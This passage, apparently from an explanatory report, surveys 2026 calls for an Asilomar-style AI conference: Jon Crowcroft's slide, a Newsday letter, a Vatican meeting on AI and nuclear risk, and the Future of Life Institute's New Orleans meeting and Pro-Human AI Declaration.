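Other people called for a meeting about AI in general in 2026. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made the case on a single slide, *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*. He compared AI to recombinant DNA and called it "too dangerous to let loose". He offered two alternatives, more research and, apparently as a joke, the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In October, a letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) called for AI companies and scientists to organise a conference like the one in 1975. Neither the slide nor the letter specified which AI work such a meeting should stop or allow, as the biologists had to do for their own research in 1975.

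Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reports that they warned of AI eroding human control over nuclear decisions and urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. They also called on the public to mobilise, whereas the Asilomar secretariat had mainly addressed governments, companies and specialists.

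The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had brought the heads of AI companies to Asilomar in 2017, deliberately left the industry out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. About 90 people attended, including union representatives, religious leaders and conservative commentators, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge. Emilia Javorsky of FLI said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published in March. Its supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. FLI hopes this coalition will push governments to limit AI companies, so it no longer needs the companies' agreement first.
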